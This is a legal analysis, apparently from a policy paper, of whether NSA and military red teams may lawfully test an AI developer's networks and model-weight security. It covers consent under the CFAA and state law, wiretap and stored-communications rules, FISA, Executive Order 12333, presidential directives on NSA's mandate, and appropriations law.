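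Picard thought that the CFAA's exceptions made the military's position worse, because under an ordinary rule of interpretation, a list of exceptions implies that nothing else is exempt. Obeying orders would not help either. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court made a naval captain pay damages for seizing a ship on the President's instructions, because the instructions went further than the statute allowed.

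The Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, took the opposite view in a speech to Cyber Command's lawyers in March 2020. In *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, he argued that Congress passed the CFAA to protect government computers and banks from hackers, and gave no clear sign that it wanted to limit the President's direction of military operations. He added that later statutes had affirmed the President's power to order operations in cyberspace. Chesney (2020), in *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace*, agreed, and thought that Congress had failed to anticipate military activity when it drafted the exception.

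Ney cited *Nardone* too, and the opinion supports both sides in part. The Court recognised an old rule that general words in a statute do not bind the government where they would take away one of its established powers. They also do not bind officials where the result would be absurd, such as a speeding ticket for the driver of a fire engine answering an alarm. But it also held that general words do bind the government when the statute is meant to prevent "injury and wrong".

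Ney seems right about the operations he was discussing. It would be strange if a law against hacking protected a foreign military's servers from the US armed forces. But his conclusion covers only properly authorised operations "abroad against foreign actors", and most of his reasons are weaker when the computer belongs to an American company. Protecting such companies is now a large part of what the CFAA does. The later statutes he relied on mainly concern foreign threats. And it would not be absurd to require an Army red team to get the owner's permission, as every commercial tester must.

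Picard has the better argument for tests inside the United States, although no court has ruled on it. The gap in section 1030(f) matters only when consent turns out to be incomplete, because a military team with valid consent for every machine it touches does not need an exception.

### State hacking laws and federal policy

Section 1030(f) is an exception only to the federal computer-crime law, and Berris notes that all fifty states have their own. The owner's consent usually matters under state law too, but the details vary. In Texas, where developers have put some very large AI data centres, it is an offence to access a computer without the owner's "effective consent". A developer that rents a cluster may well count as an owner, because the state's definition of an owner includes anyone with the right to restrict access.

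Under Texas law, however, consent is not effective if somebody uses it for a purpose other than the one the owner gave it for. The NSA operator who passed a message to intelligence analysts would not violate the CFAA but might violate Texas law.

Federal officers have some protection from state prosecution. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court held that California could not try a deputy US marshal who had shot a man while guarding one of the justices. Courts applying *Neagle* generally ask whether federal law authorised what the officer did, and whether the officer did no more than was necessary and proper. An NSA or Army operator facing state charges could raise this defence and have the case moved to a federal court. But the defence again depends on whether the agency had the power to run the test.

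A National Guard unit on state active duty is not acting for the federal government, so it would normally have no such immunity. Its own state might protect it by statute, but that would help little if the developer's cluster were in another state.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test for or fix security flaws and designed to avoid harm. Under the policy, they should also charge a person with exceeding authorised access only if code or settings, not just a contract, divide the computer into permitted and forbidden areas. A tester who opened the personnel folder would therefore probably avoid federal prosecution, whatever footnote 8 means.

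Planning a government test around that policy would be unwise because the department can change it at any time, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue. It also fits NSA badly, since an operator who keeps anything for intelligence purposes is no longer working solely on security.

### Consents for the eight-week test

No single signature would cover all the systems that government operators might reach in the eight-week test of the AI developer.

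| Who must consent | What the consent covers | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through an officer who can bind it | Its computers, rented machines and accounts with suppliers, and any changes the testers may make to them | Almost every step is an offence under (a)(2), and deliberate changes may be offences under (a)(5)(A) |
| The data centre's owner | Its networks, shared storage and management equipment | Testers must stay on the machines the developer rents, and the owner may still object to their being there |
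| Other tenants | Their own machines and data | The rules of engagement must put these off limits, since nobody is likely to ask the tenants |
| Suppliers of email, chat, code storage and logins | The suppliers' own software and servers | Testers may use the developer's accounts, within the suppliers' terms, but may not attack the services |
| Employees | Personal phones, computers and home networks | Testers must avoid these devices, and their software must quit if it lands on one |

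The developer's consent should name the agency as well as the systems, because an officer who approved "a security test" may not have had NSA in mind. It should also cover copying. If the aim is to take a dummy file, permission to copy the real weights is unnecessary and increases the harm a mistake could do.

At least one person at the company that owns the data centre should know about the test, in case its security staff notice the operators. That person needs the authority to confirm the company's consent and must be reachable at night. An operator who can't tell who owns a machine should call before going further.

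The data centre's owner might refuse consent. The developer could still have its offices, staff accounts and rented machines tested, but the operators could not test the data centre's management network. The test would therefore leave out a network that a foreign intelligence service might attack.

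## What testers may see of other people's communications and data

A company can let government testers read messages addressed to the company itself. It can't consent for employees who write to each other or to outsiders, so the employees have to agree too, and a clear notice at login is usually enough for that. Access to customers' data is harder to authorize, especially if the company has promised to keep the data private.

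Testers come across other people's communications and data because they search for passwords, which people leave in emails, chat threads and personal folders. With administrator rights on a machine, testers can open almost everything on it, whoever wrote it. An AI developer may also hold logs of the questions and documents its customers enter into a model. These can include medical histories, unreleased source code and lawyers' drafts.

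Suppose that during the test, an NSA operator looking for a route to the model weights finds a log of two million customer prompts on one of the developer's rented machines. The developer's consent makes the operator's access to the machine lawful under the CFAA, but other laws determine whether the operator may open the log.

### Messages in transit

The Wiretap Act's main prohibition makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication, normally punishable by up to five years in prison (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023). Courts have generally taken interception to mean acquiring a message while it is being transmitted. The act therefore covers a tester who records network traffic to catch passwords, but not one who opens last month's email.

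Under section 2511(2)(c), a person "acting under color of law" (with official authority) may intercept a message if one party to it has consented beforehand. An employee's consent therefore also covers messages that outsiders send to that employee. Consent need not be signed. The Justice Department's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived guide for prosecutors, explains that courts can infer it from circumstances showing that the person knowingly agreed.

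Another exception lets a communications provider's employees and agents intercept messages in the normal course of their work if this is a "necessary incident" to protecting the provider's rights or property. A developer that runs its own email and chat could argue that it is a provider and that the testers are its agents.

Most cases on this exception involve telephone companies in the 1970s trying to catch callers who used "blue boxes" to avoid long-distance charges. One court accepted recordings of two minutes or less, made only while a blue box was in use. Another objected when a company recorded all of a suspect's calls. By that standard, capturing login traffic for an hour is much easier to defend than capturing all traffic for a week.

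The exception protects only the provider's own property. If an operator records traffic on the data centre's shared switches, it may capture other tenants' messages. The developer can't authorise that as either a party to those messages or a provider.

### EINSTEIN 2 and the login banner

The government has dealt with a similar problem on its own networks with EINSTEIN 2, a Homeland Security system for detecting intrusions into civilian federal agencies. Its sensors copied all the traffic between an agency and the internet and compared the copy with the signatures of known malicious code. The system kept only the packets that matched, but those could include the full text of an email, which analysts could read.

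The Office of Legal Counsel's *Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* (2009) found the system lawful if agencies obtained their employees' consent. The office advises the executive branch on the law, but its opinions don't bind courts. A model banner told employees that they had "no reasonable expectation of privacy" on government computers, and that the government could monitor, intercept and search anything on them for any lawful purpose. Employees had to click "I AGREE" to continue.

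The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an agency could consent to the interception of messages sent to the agency itself, such as a form submitted through its website. But it could not consent for its employees, even though it owned their computers. Each employee had to agree, and clicking through the monitoring banner was enough. People who emailed an employee did not have to see a banner, because they took the risk that the recipient had agreed to monitoring. This applied even if they wrote to the employee's personal account and did not know the employee would open the message at work.

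In August 2009, under a new administration, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Reaffirming Use of the EINSTEIN 2.0 Intrusion-Detection System* reached the same conclusions. Both opinions warned that managers could undo a banner's effect by contradicting it. They cited a ruling that a police officer's pager messages were private despite a written policy, because superiors had indicated that they would not read them. The Supreme Court later reversed that ruling because it found the search reasonable anyway, but the warning is still sensible.

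The banner approach should work for most of a developer's staff, but the wording matters. Many workplace policies mention only monitoring by the employer. The August opinion cites a Supreme Court case suggesting that an employee might have a reasonable expectation of privacy against the police even without one against a supervisor. The notice should therefore say that outside security testers, including government agencies, may see what is on the developer's systems. A permanent notice will not reveal when a test is happening.

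The approach works less well for customers. A federal employee saw a short banner that named the government, whereas a customer usually accepts long terms of service that are unlikely to mention NSA. The developer may also have promised privacy in its advertising or in contracts with businesses, which would contradict the notice just as the police officer's superiors contradicted the pager policy. Unlike people who submit a form to a federal agency, people who ask a chatbot about a rash don't expect the government to read what they write.

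The developer may not need its customers' consent under the Wiretap Act, although the law on this is unsettled. A prompt goes to the developer's own computers, which answer it, so the developer is arguably a party to the communication, just as an agency is when it receives a web form. That argument is reasonable for the developer's own chatbot but weaker if a hospital has built a service on the developer's model, because the patients think they are writing to the hospital.

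State law could also expose the developer to lawsuits. Wiretap laws in some states, including California, can require everyone in a conversation to consent. The August opinion concluded that states could not enforce such laws against EINSTEIN, because they would obstruct a federal programme. That conclusion protects federal agencies and their agents, but it would not clearly protect a California company that helped them or a National Guard unit on state active duty.

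Section 2511 might protect the developer. It bars lawsuits against a provider for helping with an interception if the Attorney General or certain other officials have certified in writing that the law requires no warrant and that the interception meets all statutory requirements. The certificate must specify what help the provider will give and for how long. A developer could ask for one before the test. However, the protection covers help given to people "authorized by law" to intercept communications, so the Attorney General would first have to be satisfied that the agency had that authority.

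### Stored messages

The log of prompts is a stored file, so the Stored Communications Act matters more than the Wiretap Act. Section 2701 of Title 18 makes it an offence to obtain stored messages by breaking into a facility that provides a communication service. But section 2701(c) exempts conduct that the service's provider has authorised, and lets users authorise access to their own messages.

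If the developer runs its own mail server, its permission is enough. If it buys email from an outside company, that company is the provider, and the testers should get permission from either the provider or the employees whose mailboxes they want to search.

Paying for its email accounts doesn't by itself let the developer consent to the release of an email's contents. Normally the sender or a recipient has to consent. As the provider's customer, the developer could argue that it can consent to the release of records about the use of an account, such as login times. In another opinion from August 2009, the Justice Department (2009) treated the government as the "customer or subscriber" of its internet provider, able to consent to the release of certain information under the same exception.

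Under section 2702, a company that offers communication or computing services to the public may not knowingly divulge its customers' stored messages. A developer's internal email is probably not a public service, but its chatbot is available to anyone. If the developer invites NSA onto a machine that stores customers' prompts, a customer could argue that the developer has divulged them.

The developer could answer that the prompts were addressed to it, or that the disclosure was necessary to protect its property. It could also argue that a log kept for fixing faults isn't in "electronic storage", which in this law means temporary storage on the way to delivery or a backup copy. These arguments are decent when applied to people who use the developer's own chatbot, but weaker for the hospital, which may be paying the developer only to process its data, an arrangement covered by a stricter part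 of section 2702.

### Shared control and the Fourth Amendment

Government testers are also subject to the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Consent normally makes a search reasonable, and it can come from someone who shares control of the property, which the Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Matlock* (1974) means having joint access or control for most purposes. But in *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Court held that a hotel clerk could not let the police search a guest's room, even though hotel staff could go in to clean.

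An employer can usually consent to a search of a work computer. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), a federal appeals court upheld such consent where the company owned the computer and monitored employees' use of it.

Whether the developer shares control of the prompts depends on how it treats them. If its engineers routinely read the log to fix faults and improve the model, it probably shares control. If its contract with the hospital bars the developer's staff from looking at prompts and requires the developer to delete them quickly, it is more like the hotel clerk.

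In 2009, the Office of Legal Counsel relied heavily on the idea that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to someone else. Courts have since narrowed that idea. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in emails stored with a provider, even if the provider can read them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's past location records from a phone company. Neither case concerned a security test, but both make it risky to assume that customers have no rights in a company's logs.

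The office also argued that EINSTEIN would be reasonable even if it did search people's messages, because the government was protecting its own networks and the sensors looked only for malicious code. It compared the scanning to an airport metal detector. A red team operator who browses a company's folders is much more intrusive, and the network belongs to the company, not the government. The government could reply that the test is short, the owner asked for it, and it helps protect the customers whose data is at risk. That reply would be stronger if the team searched with a program that recognised passwords and showed operators only the matches.

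### When a test becomes surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) makes it a felony for officials to conduct "electronic surveillance" without legal authority. Section 1801(f) of Title 50 defines the term in four ways. One definition covers acquiring, inside the United States, the contents of a wire communication to or from somebody in the country without the consent of any party. Another covers using a surveillance device to get information in other ways, if people could reasonably expect privacy and the police would need a warrant.

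Neither definition depends on whether the official wants foreign intelligence. An operator who records network traffic only to steal a password could therefore be conducting electronic surveillance. The Office of Legal Counsel interpreted consent in FISA the same way as in the Wiretap Act, so a banner that satisfies the Wiretap Act should usually satisfy FISA too.

FISA has a narrow exception for testing equipment, now in section 1805(g). The 1978 text in the Statutes at Large allows officials to test "the capability of electronic equipment" through surveillance that does not target any particular person, under procedures approved by the Attorney General. They may do this only if it would be unreasonable to get consent from the people whose messages the test picks up. The test must be no longer or broader than necessary, and the testers may use what they acquire only to judge the equipment.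 According to PolicyRisk, which summarises federal statutes, tests longer than 90 days need the Attorney General's approval.

NSA would be unwise to rely on section 1805(g) for a red team test. Parts of the section would suit the eight-week test, since it would finish within 90 days and asking two million customers for consent would be impractical. But Congress appears to have been thinking of tests of the government's own listening equipment, whereas a red team tests a company's defences, including its staff. A red team also picks out particular people, such as an administrator who may have useful passwords, so its test would often fail the condition against targeting.

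Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities, also sets limits. It allows intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The Defense Department's procedures are in Manual 5240.01. NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) reproduces the manual but replaces its general references to defence intelligence agencies with NSA's name.

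These procedures could apply to a network test even though the test isn't meant to gather intelligence or learn about anybody. Under the manual's definition, NSA collects information when it receives it, even if somebody volunteers it or NSA doesn't keep it. The definition excludes information that an employee only views in an outside repository without copying, saving or using it. NSA could still argue that the procedures don't apply because a network test isn't an intelligence activity.

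If an operator opens the log on the developer's machine, sees what it is and closes it, they have therefore probably not collected anything. Copying the log to an NSA server would be collection if the manual applies. The executive order allows agencies to collect information with the consent of "the person concerned". The developer can consent to the collection of information about itself, but not about two million other people.

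The developer should be wary if NSA says it does not regard the test as collection, because this could mean that NSA does not think it has to follow the manual's limits on keeping and sharing information.

NSA's minimisation rules, which limit what it keeps about US persons, would not fill the gap very well. The main set governs signals intelligence and was written for foreign interception, not invited tests of American companies. It generally requires NSA to destroy messages solely between US persons that it intercepts by accident, with exceptions for such things as evidence of a crime. Manual 5240.01 can let NSA hold incidentally collected information for up to five years while deciding whether it may keep it permanently, which is far too long for a customer log from an eight-week test. The rules of engagement should set a much shorter limit.

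### Communications security monitoring

The military has long listened to its own communications to find out what an enemy could learn from them. The Department of Defense's *Communications Security (COMSEC) Monitoring* (2018) sets the current rules for this and makes NSA the department's focal point. Users must get proper notice, such as a login banner, a sticker on the device, or a statement on the cover of the official telephone book.

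The department may not monitor systems that its contractors own or lease for their own use unless the contractor's chief executive or a designee approves in writing. The general counsel of the military organisation doing the monitoring must also give a written opinion that the contractor's employees will get enough notice.

It is less clear whether a red team test now needs that letter. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Communications Security (COMSEC) Monitoring and Information Assurance (IA) Readiness Testing* (2007), expressly covered penetration testing by red teams. Tests of contractors required the chief executive's approval, and testers had to avoid recording irrelevant messages where they could. The 2018 version dropped readiness testing from its title and definitions. Testers still need the letter if their work on a contractor's systems includes communications security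 monitoring. Any requirement for a letter covering other parts of a test would have to come from another source.

Neither version sets out a procedure for testing a company with no military contract, but their safeguards would be a good model for a test of an AI developer. The current rules also forbid the department from using monitoring results to produce foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and many customers would want the same promise from NSA.

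### What testers may keep and pass on

Ideally, the operators would never read the log of prompts. They can show that a thief could have taken it by recording its name, size and location, and the account that could open it. If the developer wants proof that they could get a file out, it can plant a second log of invented prompts for them to copy. Any real prompts they copy by mistake should stay on the developer's machines until a trusted agent has seen them deleted.

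Operators may still notice evidence of a crime, such as an email about bribing an official. The Department of Defense requires people doing communications security monitoring of its own systems to refer to a commander or law enforcement agency any information that directly relates to a significant crime. They must also promptly tell their general counsel, and prosecutors must consult that counsel before using the results. Those rules would not automatically govern a test of a private company. But Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to keep and share incidentally obtained information that may indicate a crime, and section 271 of Title 10 lets the military give civilian police information collected during normal operations.

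These powers don't make an unlawful search lawful. If the developer's consent did not cover a mailbox, a defendant could ask a court to exclude what the testers found there. The Wiretap Act also makes it a crime to disclose a message knowing that it came from an illegal interception.

Frequent referrals to law enforcement would also make the tests harder to defend. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given the results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to help the patients, but the threat of arrest was central to its policy. The Office of Legal Counsel distinguished EINSTEIN from that case because sharing information with law enforcement was at most a side effect of the program. Testers should therefore report serious crimes they come across but not search for them.

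If the team finds a real intruder inside the network, it should tell the trusted agents immediately. Section 2511(2)(i) lets officials intercept a computer trespasser's messages, but no one else's, if the computer's owner or operator agrees and the messages are likely to be relevant to a lawful investigation. A red team isn't conducting an investigation, so the FBI would normally have to take over any monitoring of the intruder.

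The trespasser exception doesn't cover employees whose contracts give them access to the computer. If an engineer is stealing the weights, the investigators would need another legal basis, such as the engineer's consent through the login banner.

If the intruder works for a foreign government, NSA will want to keep the intruder's tools and internet addresses for its intelligence work. Customers have little reason to object as long as their own data is not mixed in. The developer and NSA should agree on what NSA may keep before the test starts, because they will have little time to negotiate once they find somebody stealing the weights.

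## Whether NSA has the power to test private companies

NSA can legally justify testing a system that a company runs for the military or an intelligence agency, and it has a reasonable case for testing a defense contractor that asks. No public law clearly lets it attack the network of a company with no such tie to the government, even if the company consents. AI developers became a partial exception in June 2026, when the President told NSA to help willing developers protect their technology, but NSA must rely on existing law for the authority and money to do so.

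The answer also decides whether NSA can rely on the CFAA's exception for intelligence agencies, which covers only activity that is lawfully authorised.

Presidential directives matter more for NSA than for most agencies. President Truman created it with a secret memorandum in 1952, and Congress has never given it a general charter, although some statutes cover parts of its work. Its job of protecting computers comes mostly from directives.

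### The mandate from 1984 to 2026

The broadest of these was *National Security Decision Directive Number 145*, which President Reagan signed in 1984. It covered classified information, other sensitive government information, and private information whose loss could harm national security. The government was to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" companies in assessing how vulnerable their systems were and how to protect them. The directive made NSA's director the "national manager" for this work, under the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary could supply technical help to private institutions.

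The directive in force in 1985 came closer than any later one to authorising NSA to test an ordinary company's network. The director's express power to examine systems covered only the government's own, but an NSA lawyer could have argued that breaking into a willing company's network assisted the company by showing it where it was vulnerable.

In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy under the directive to protect a wide range of unclassified information. Officials had also visited companies that sold access to databases, including the owner of Lexis and Nexis, to ask about their foreign customers. The industry, librarians and members of Congress objected, and the White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

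Congress then passed the Computer Security Act, which left NSA to give technical advice to the civilian agency in charge of security standards. The act covered federal computers, so it did not forbid NSA to help a private company, but it makes it hard to argue that Congress had quietly accepted a wider role for NSA.

President George H. W. Bush narrowed the mandate in the White House's *National Security Directive 42* (1990). It let NSA's director examine the government's national security systems and allowed technical help for "government contractors", whereas the 1984 text had included private institutions generally. Section 10(d) said that nothing in the directive gave authority to "operate programs concerning security of systems other than national security systems". For the next 36 years, any authority for NSA to test an ordinary company had to come from another source.

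*Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security* (Biden, 2022) gave the national manager, NSA's director, more power without much widening the mandate. The director could order agencies to act against threats to national security systems, including systems that another organisation ran for an agency. The orders went to the head of the agency, so NSA could not use them to command a company directly.

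President Trump signed the current text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on 12 June 2026. It rescinded both the 1990 directive and Biden's memorandum. NSA's director remains the national manager and has two powers relevant to network tests. The director can provide cybersecurity services and technical assistance, on request, to the owners and operators of national security systems. The director can also examine those systems and evaluate their vulnerability to foreign interception and exploitation, after advising the chief information officer of the agency that owns or operates them.

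The 2026 memorandum does not repeat the disclaimer in section 10(d). NSA needs a grant of power, and omitting the disclaimer doesn't supply one, though a lawyer might argue that the omission implies broader authority. The memorandum lets the national manager "partner and collaborate" with the private sector, but only to carry out the responsibilities it assigns, nearly all of which concern national security systems.

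### When a company's system counts

A private company can operate a national security system. Under 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), the term covers a system that a contractor uses or operates on an agency's behalf if, for example, the system handles classified information or is critical to a military mission. The National Law Review (2026) noted that the June memorandum applies to such contractors.

If an AI developer installs and runs its model on a classified network for an intelligence agency, NSA could test that installation at the developer's request, or on its own initiative after telling the agency's chief information officer. The legal basis would be about as good as for testing a government network. The test could be useful because the installation might hold a copy of the model weights.

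But in the eight-week test, the weights are on a commercial cluster. Having a government customer doesn't make all of a company's computers national security systems. A foreign intelligence service would probably prefer to target the commercial cluster, since more people use it and its owner may not have built it to protect classified information.

The June memorandum can be read more broadly because it also includes systems described in 44 U.S.C. 3553(e)(2). These are systems operated by the Department of Defense, by its contractors, or by others on its behalf that process information whose theft or disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on the department's mission. If the military came to depend on one developer's model, NSA could argue that the developer's own cluster qualifies.

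That argument is clever, but it takes the words out of context. The surrounding statute is about the security of federal information and of systems that serve federal agencies. A cluster that a company uses to train a product for millions of customers does not obviously operate on the department's behalf. The argument would be much stronger if the developer had set aside part of the cluster for military work.

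### Lending people to another agency

Executive Order 12333 adds little to NSA's own power. Most of the director's functions listed in section 1.7(c) concern signals intelligence. The one on security only makes the director national manager for national security systems "as established in law and policy", which refers back to the memorandum.

Section 2.6 is more useful because it allows intelligence agencies to provide specialised equipment, technical knowledge or expert staff "for use by any department or agency". The general counsel of the lending agency or its department must approve each loan of staff. Intelligence agencies may also give civil authorities other help if no law prevents it. NSA could therefore use section 2.6 to answer a request from CISA, but not one from a developer, because a private company is not a department, agency or civil authority.

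The Economy Act, 31 U.S.C. 1535, provides a way to pay for this. It lets one federal agency order services from another if four conditions are met:

- The ordering agency has money available for the purpose.
- Its head decides that the order is in the government's best interest.
- The other agency can provide the service.
- A commercial firm could not provide it as conveniently or cheaply.

The last condition is awkward because plenty of commercial firms sell penetration tests. CISA would have to explain what NSA's operators could do that a contractor couldn't. That would be easy if the operators were using classified knowledge of how a particular foreign intelligence service works. If CISA is merely short of testers, hiring a company might be cheaper.

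The Economy Act doesn't enlarge CISA's powers either. CISA can buy from NSA only what CISA could lawfully do or buy itself, and the money stays subject to the limits Congress put on it. A CISA-led test with NSA operators would therefore be lawful only for a company that CISA is allowed to help. CISA would also have to stay in charge. If CISA signed the paperwork while NSA chose the target, ran the operation and kept the findings, a sceptical auditor would probably call it an NSA test.

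CISA could instead borrow NSA staff. Section 652 of Title 6 allows them to work at CISA on detail for "analytic functions and related duties". Studying the results of a test clearly fits that description, but breaking into a server probably does not.

### The AI Security Center

The statutes on NSA's AI Security Center are the most promising source of a power to test AI developers. General Nakasone announced the centre shortly before he left NSA, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*. He placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

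Congress gave the Artificial Intelligence Security Center a statutory basis in December 2024, in the annual defence authorisation act. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* reproduces the text. The centre was to develop guidance on countering attacks against AI systems, promote secure use of AI among managers of national security systems and the defense industrial base, and perform "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate".

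Read literally, those last words would let the director add network tests of anybody, but courts tend to limit general words at the end of a list to things like the items before them, and both items here involve advice. The clause also concerns the functions of one office within NSA, so it is more naturally read as letting the director choose which of the agency's existing jobs that office should do than as letting him give the agency new ones.

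A broader version had failed earlier in 2024. AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) describes a proposed centre that would have a research test bed and give qualified researchers access to companies' models. Congress's decision to leave this out is weak evidence about network tests, because studying models on a test bed is different from testing a company's network.

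The next year's act helps NSA more. Since December 2025, it has also required the centre to develop guidance on protecting AI technology from theft by foreign states. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the director to identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI technologies, with a focus on cybersecurity risks, and parts of the supply chain and development process that a foreign state could exploit. While developing the guidance, the director may collaborate with companies "on a voluntary basis".

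NSA could argue that a network test is simply a thorough way to do this. To write good advice about protecting model weights, it needs to know how somebody would steal them, and testing a real developer's network would show that better than a questionnaire.

This argument is reasonable but limited. The act allows collaboration to develop guidance, so NSA has to learn something from the test that it can pass on to others. That would cover one or two tests of different kinds of developer, but not a standing service that tested each developer every year and gave the findings only to that developer. The act also refers to collaboration on "model safety and security", a phrase that does not quite describe an attack on a company's email and login systems.

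The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the provision as a duty to develop guidance and does not mention tests of companies. Another section of the same act bars the Secretary of Defense from eliminating certain red teams without a certification to Congress. Those teams help test the department's own programmes, so the section preserves their capacity but does not expand what they may test.

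Congress may soon give the AI Security Center additional functions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the committee sent to the full Senate in May 2026, has a section on them.

### The President's instruction to help AI developers

A week before he replaced the 1990 directive, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave several officials, including NSA's director (acting through the AI Security Center), 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships could include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, better security for data centres, "joint AI red-team exercises", and technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". Much of this resembles what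 Mitch and colleagues had recommended the year before.

The memorandum doesn't define a red-team exercise, so the phrase could refer only to model evaluations. But the memorandum defines "AI security" as protection across the whole "AI technology stack", which includes servers, networking and cloud services. An exercise in which NSA operators and a developer's staff attack the developer's cluster together would fit that definition. The word "joint" fits a purple-team test, in which attackers and defenders cooperate, better than a secret one.

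NSA now has a presidential instruction to help AI developers, and it no longer has to argue that the subject is outside its business. But it has no new legal power, because the White House made the instruction subject to existing law and available appropriations. A President can tell an agency how to use its existing powers, but can't give it money for a purpose Congress hasn't funded.

The 120 days ended in early October 2026. In December, VandeHei still described the leading AI companies as securing and policing themselves. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a separate executive order of 2 June that gives NSA its other role with these companies, administering classified benchmarks for their models.

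NSA could also test a company's security through joint research. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company and contribute staff, services and equipment, but not cash. NSA uses these agreements, and the June memorandum expressly mentions joint security research. An experiment to see whether a new kind of hardware protects model weights from an expert attacker could qualify, but a routine check of whether the developer has patched its servers would not, even if the agreement called it research.

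### The purpose rule

Under each of these arguments, the spending must also satisfy the purpose rule in 31 U.S.C. 1301. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applies the rule in three steps. The expense must have a logical connection to the purpose of the appropriation, no law may forbid it, and it must not fall within another appropriation, even one that has run out.

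A defense contractor's security is clearly connected to NSA's mission, since its computers may hold military information. For an AI developer with no contract, NSA would have to argue that a foreign state would gain an advantage over the United States by stealing the model weights. That is probably true, but it is also true of aircraft designs, drug research and much else. The same argument would let NSA spend its budget on protecting any valuable American company, which is too broad.

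NSA may have a better argument for testing some developers. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal AI companies' work on the mathematics of breaking encryption. NSA is responsible for the encryption that protects national security systems, so the theft of that work could directly threaten what Congress pays NSA to defend. This argument would support testing the systems that hold the research, but not others, such as payroll, unless they offered a way into the research systems.

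CISA could be a problem at the third step, because Congress gives it money to help the operators of critical infrastructure. If a developer is one of those operators, GAO might decide that CISA's appropriation specifically covers testing it, so NSA cannot use its own. NSA could reply that its test is different because it uses signals intelligence.

50 U.S.C. 3094 also normally requires Congress to have specifically authorised the funds for an intelligence activity. Congress does much of this in secret. For instance, the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill puts the amounts for each activity in a classified schedule. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that Congress has already funded tests of AI developers. If it has, NSA's position is stronger than it appears from the public law.

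An agency that spends money on the wrong purpose can sometimes correct the mistake by charging the cost to the right account. If no such account exists, the agency has probably broken the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending more than Congress has provided. Knowing and wilful violations are crimes but are almost never prosecuted. The usual consequences are a report to Congress and damage to some officials' careers.

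The question seems unlikely to reach court. A developer that had asked for the test would not sue over how NSA funded it, and customers would be more likely to sue over privacy. In practice, NSA's general counsel would decide, and GAO, NSA's inspector general and the intelligence committees could object later.

### Eligible Receiver and Perfect Citizen

NSA's past work suggests that its lawyers have taken these limits seriously. In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which an NSA red team of about 25 to 35 people (accounts differ) played hackers working for a hostile state. The team used tools anyone could get from the internet to break into real Defense Department networks, including those of the military's Pacific headquarters.

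The scenario also included attacks on power grids and emergency telephone systems in American cities, which the team only simulated. It studied how it might have disrupted the systems, and the exercise's controllers treated the attacks as successful.

Eligible Receiver is better evidence against NSA's power to attack domestic infrastructure in a test than for it, though people sometimes cite the exercise as proof of that power. The team carried out real intrusions on Defense Department networks with the approval of the department's leaders, but only simulated attacks on systems owned by private companies and local governments. The exercise does not show what NSA's lawyers would have thought if a power company had volunteered.

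The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2010 that Perfect Citizen, an NSA programme contracted to Raytheon, would place sensors in the networks of companies that ran critical infrastructure. NSA replied that the programme was only for assessing vulnerabilities and developing capabilities, and that it did not monitor communications or place sensors on utilities' systems.

EPIC later obtained some of the contract documents through a freedom of information request. According to the documents, the contract was to study vulnerabilities in "sensitive control systems", the computers that run equipment such as power stations. It was worth up to about $91 million and ran until at least 2014, and Raytheon could hire up to 28 engineers for the work. The stated reason was that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NSA's own signals intelligence systems depend on that equipment.

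NSA justified its research on civilian technology by citing the needs of the government systems it was responsible for. It might now make a similar argument about an AI developer's security, since the military uses AI. But studying a type of control system in a laboratory doesn't require access to a utility's network, and the released documents don't show that NSA ever broke into one, with or without permission.

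The public record may be incomplete. In 2010, newspapers reported that Google had asked NSA for help after Chinese hackers broke into its systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for records of any such cooperation, and in 2012 a federal appeals court allowed NSA to refuse to confirm or deny that the records existed.

### Free services for defense contractors

NSA's most relevant public work is its free help for military suppliers. The agency set up the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 and says more than 1,000 industry partners had signed up by May 2024.

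NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* describes four services. The first is a filter that blocks connections to malicious internet addresses, and the second is unpublished threat intelligence from NSA. In the third, NSA staff examine a company's internet-facing machines as an attacker would and send the company a prioritized list of problems. The fourth, Continuous Autonomous Penetration Testing, is an automated tool that small businesses can use to attack their own internal networks.

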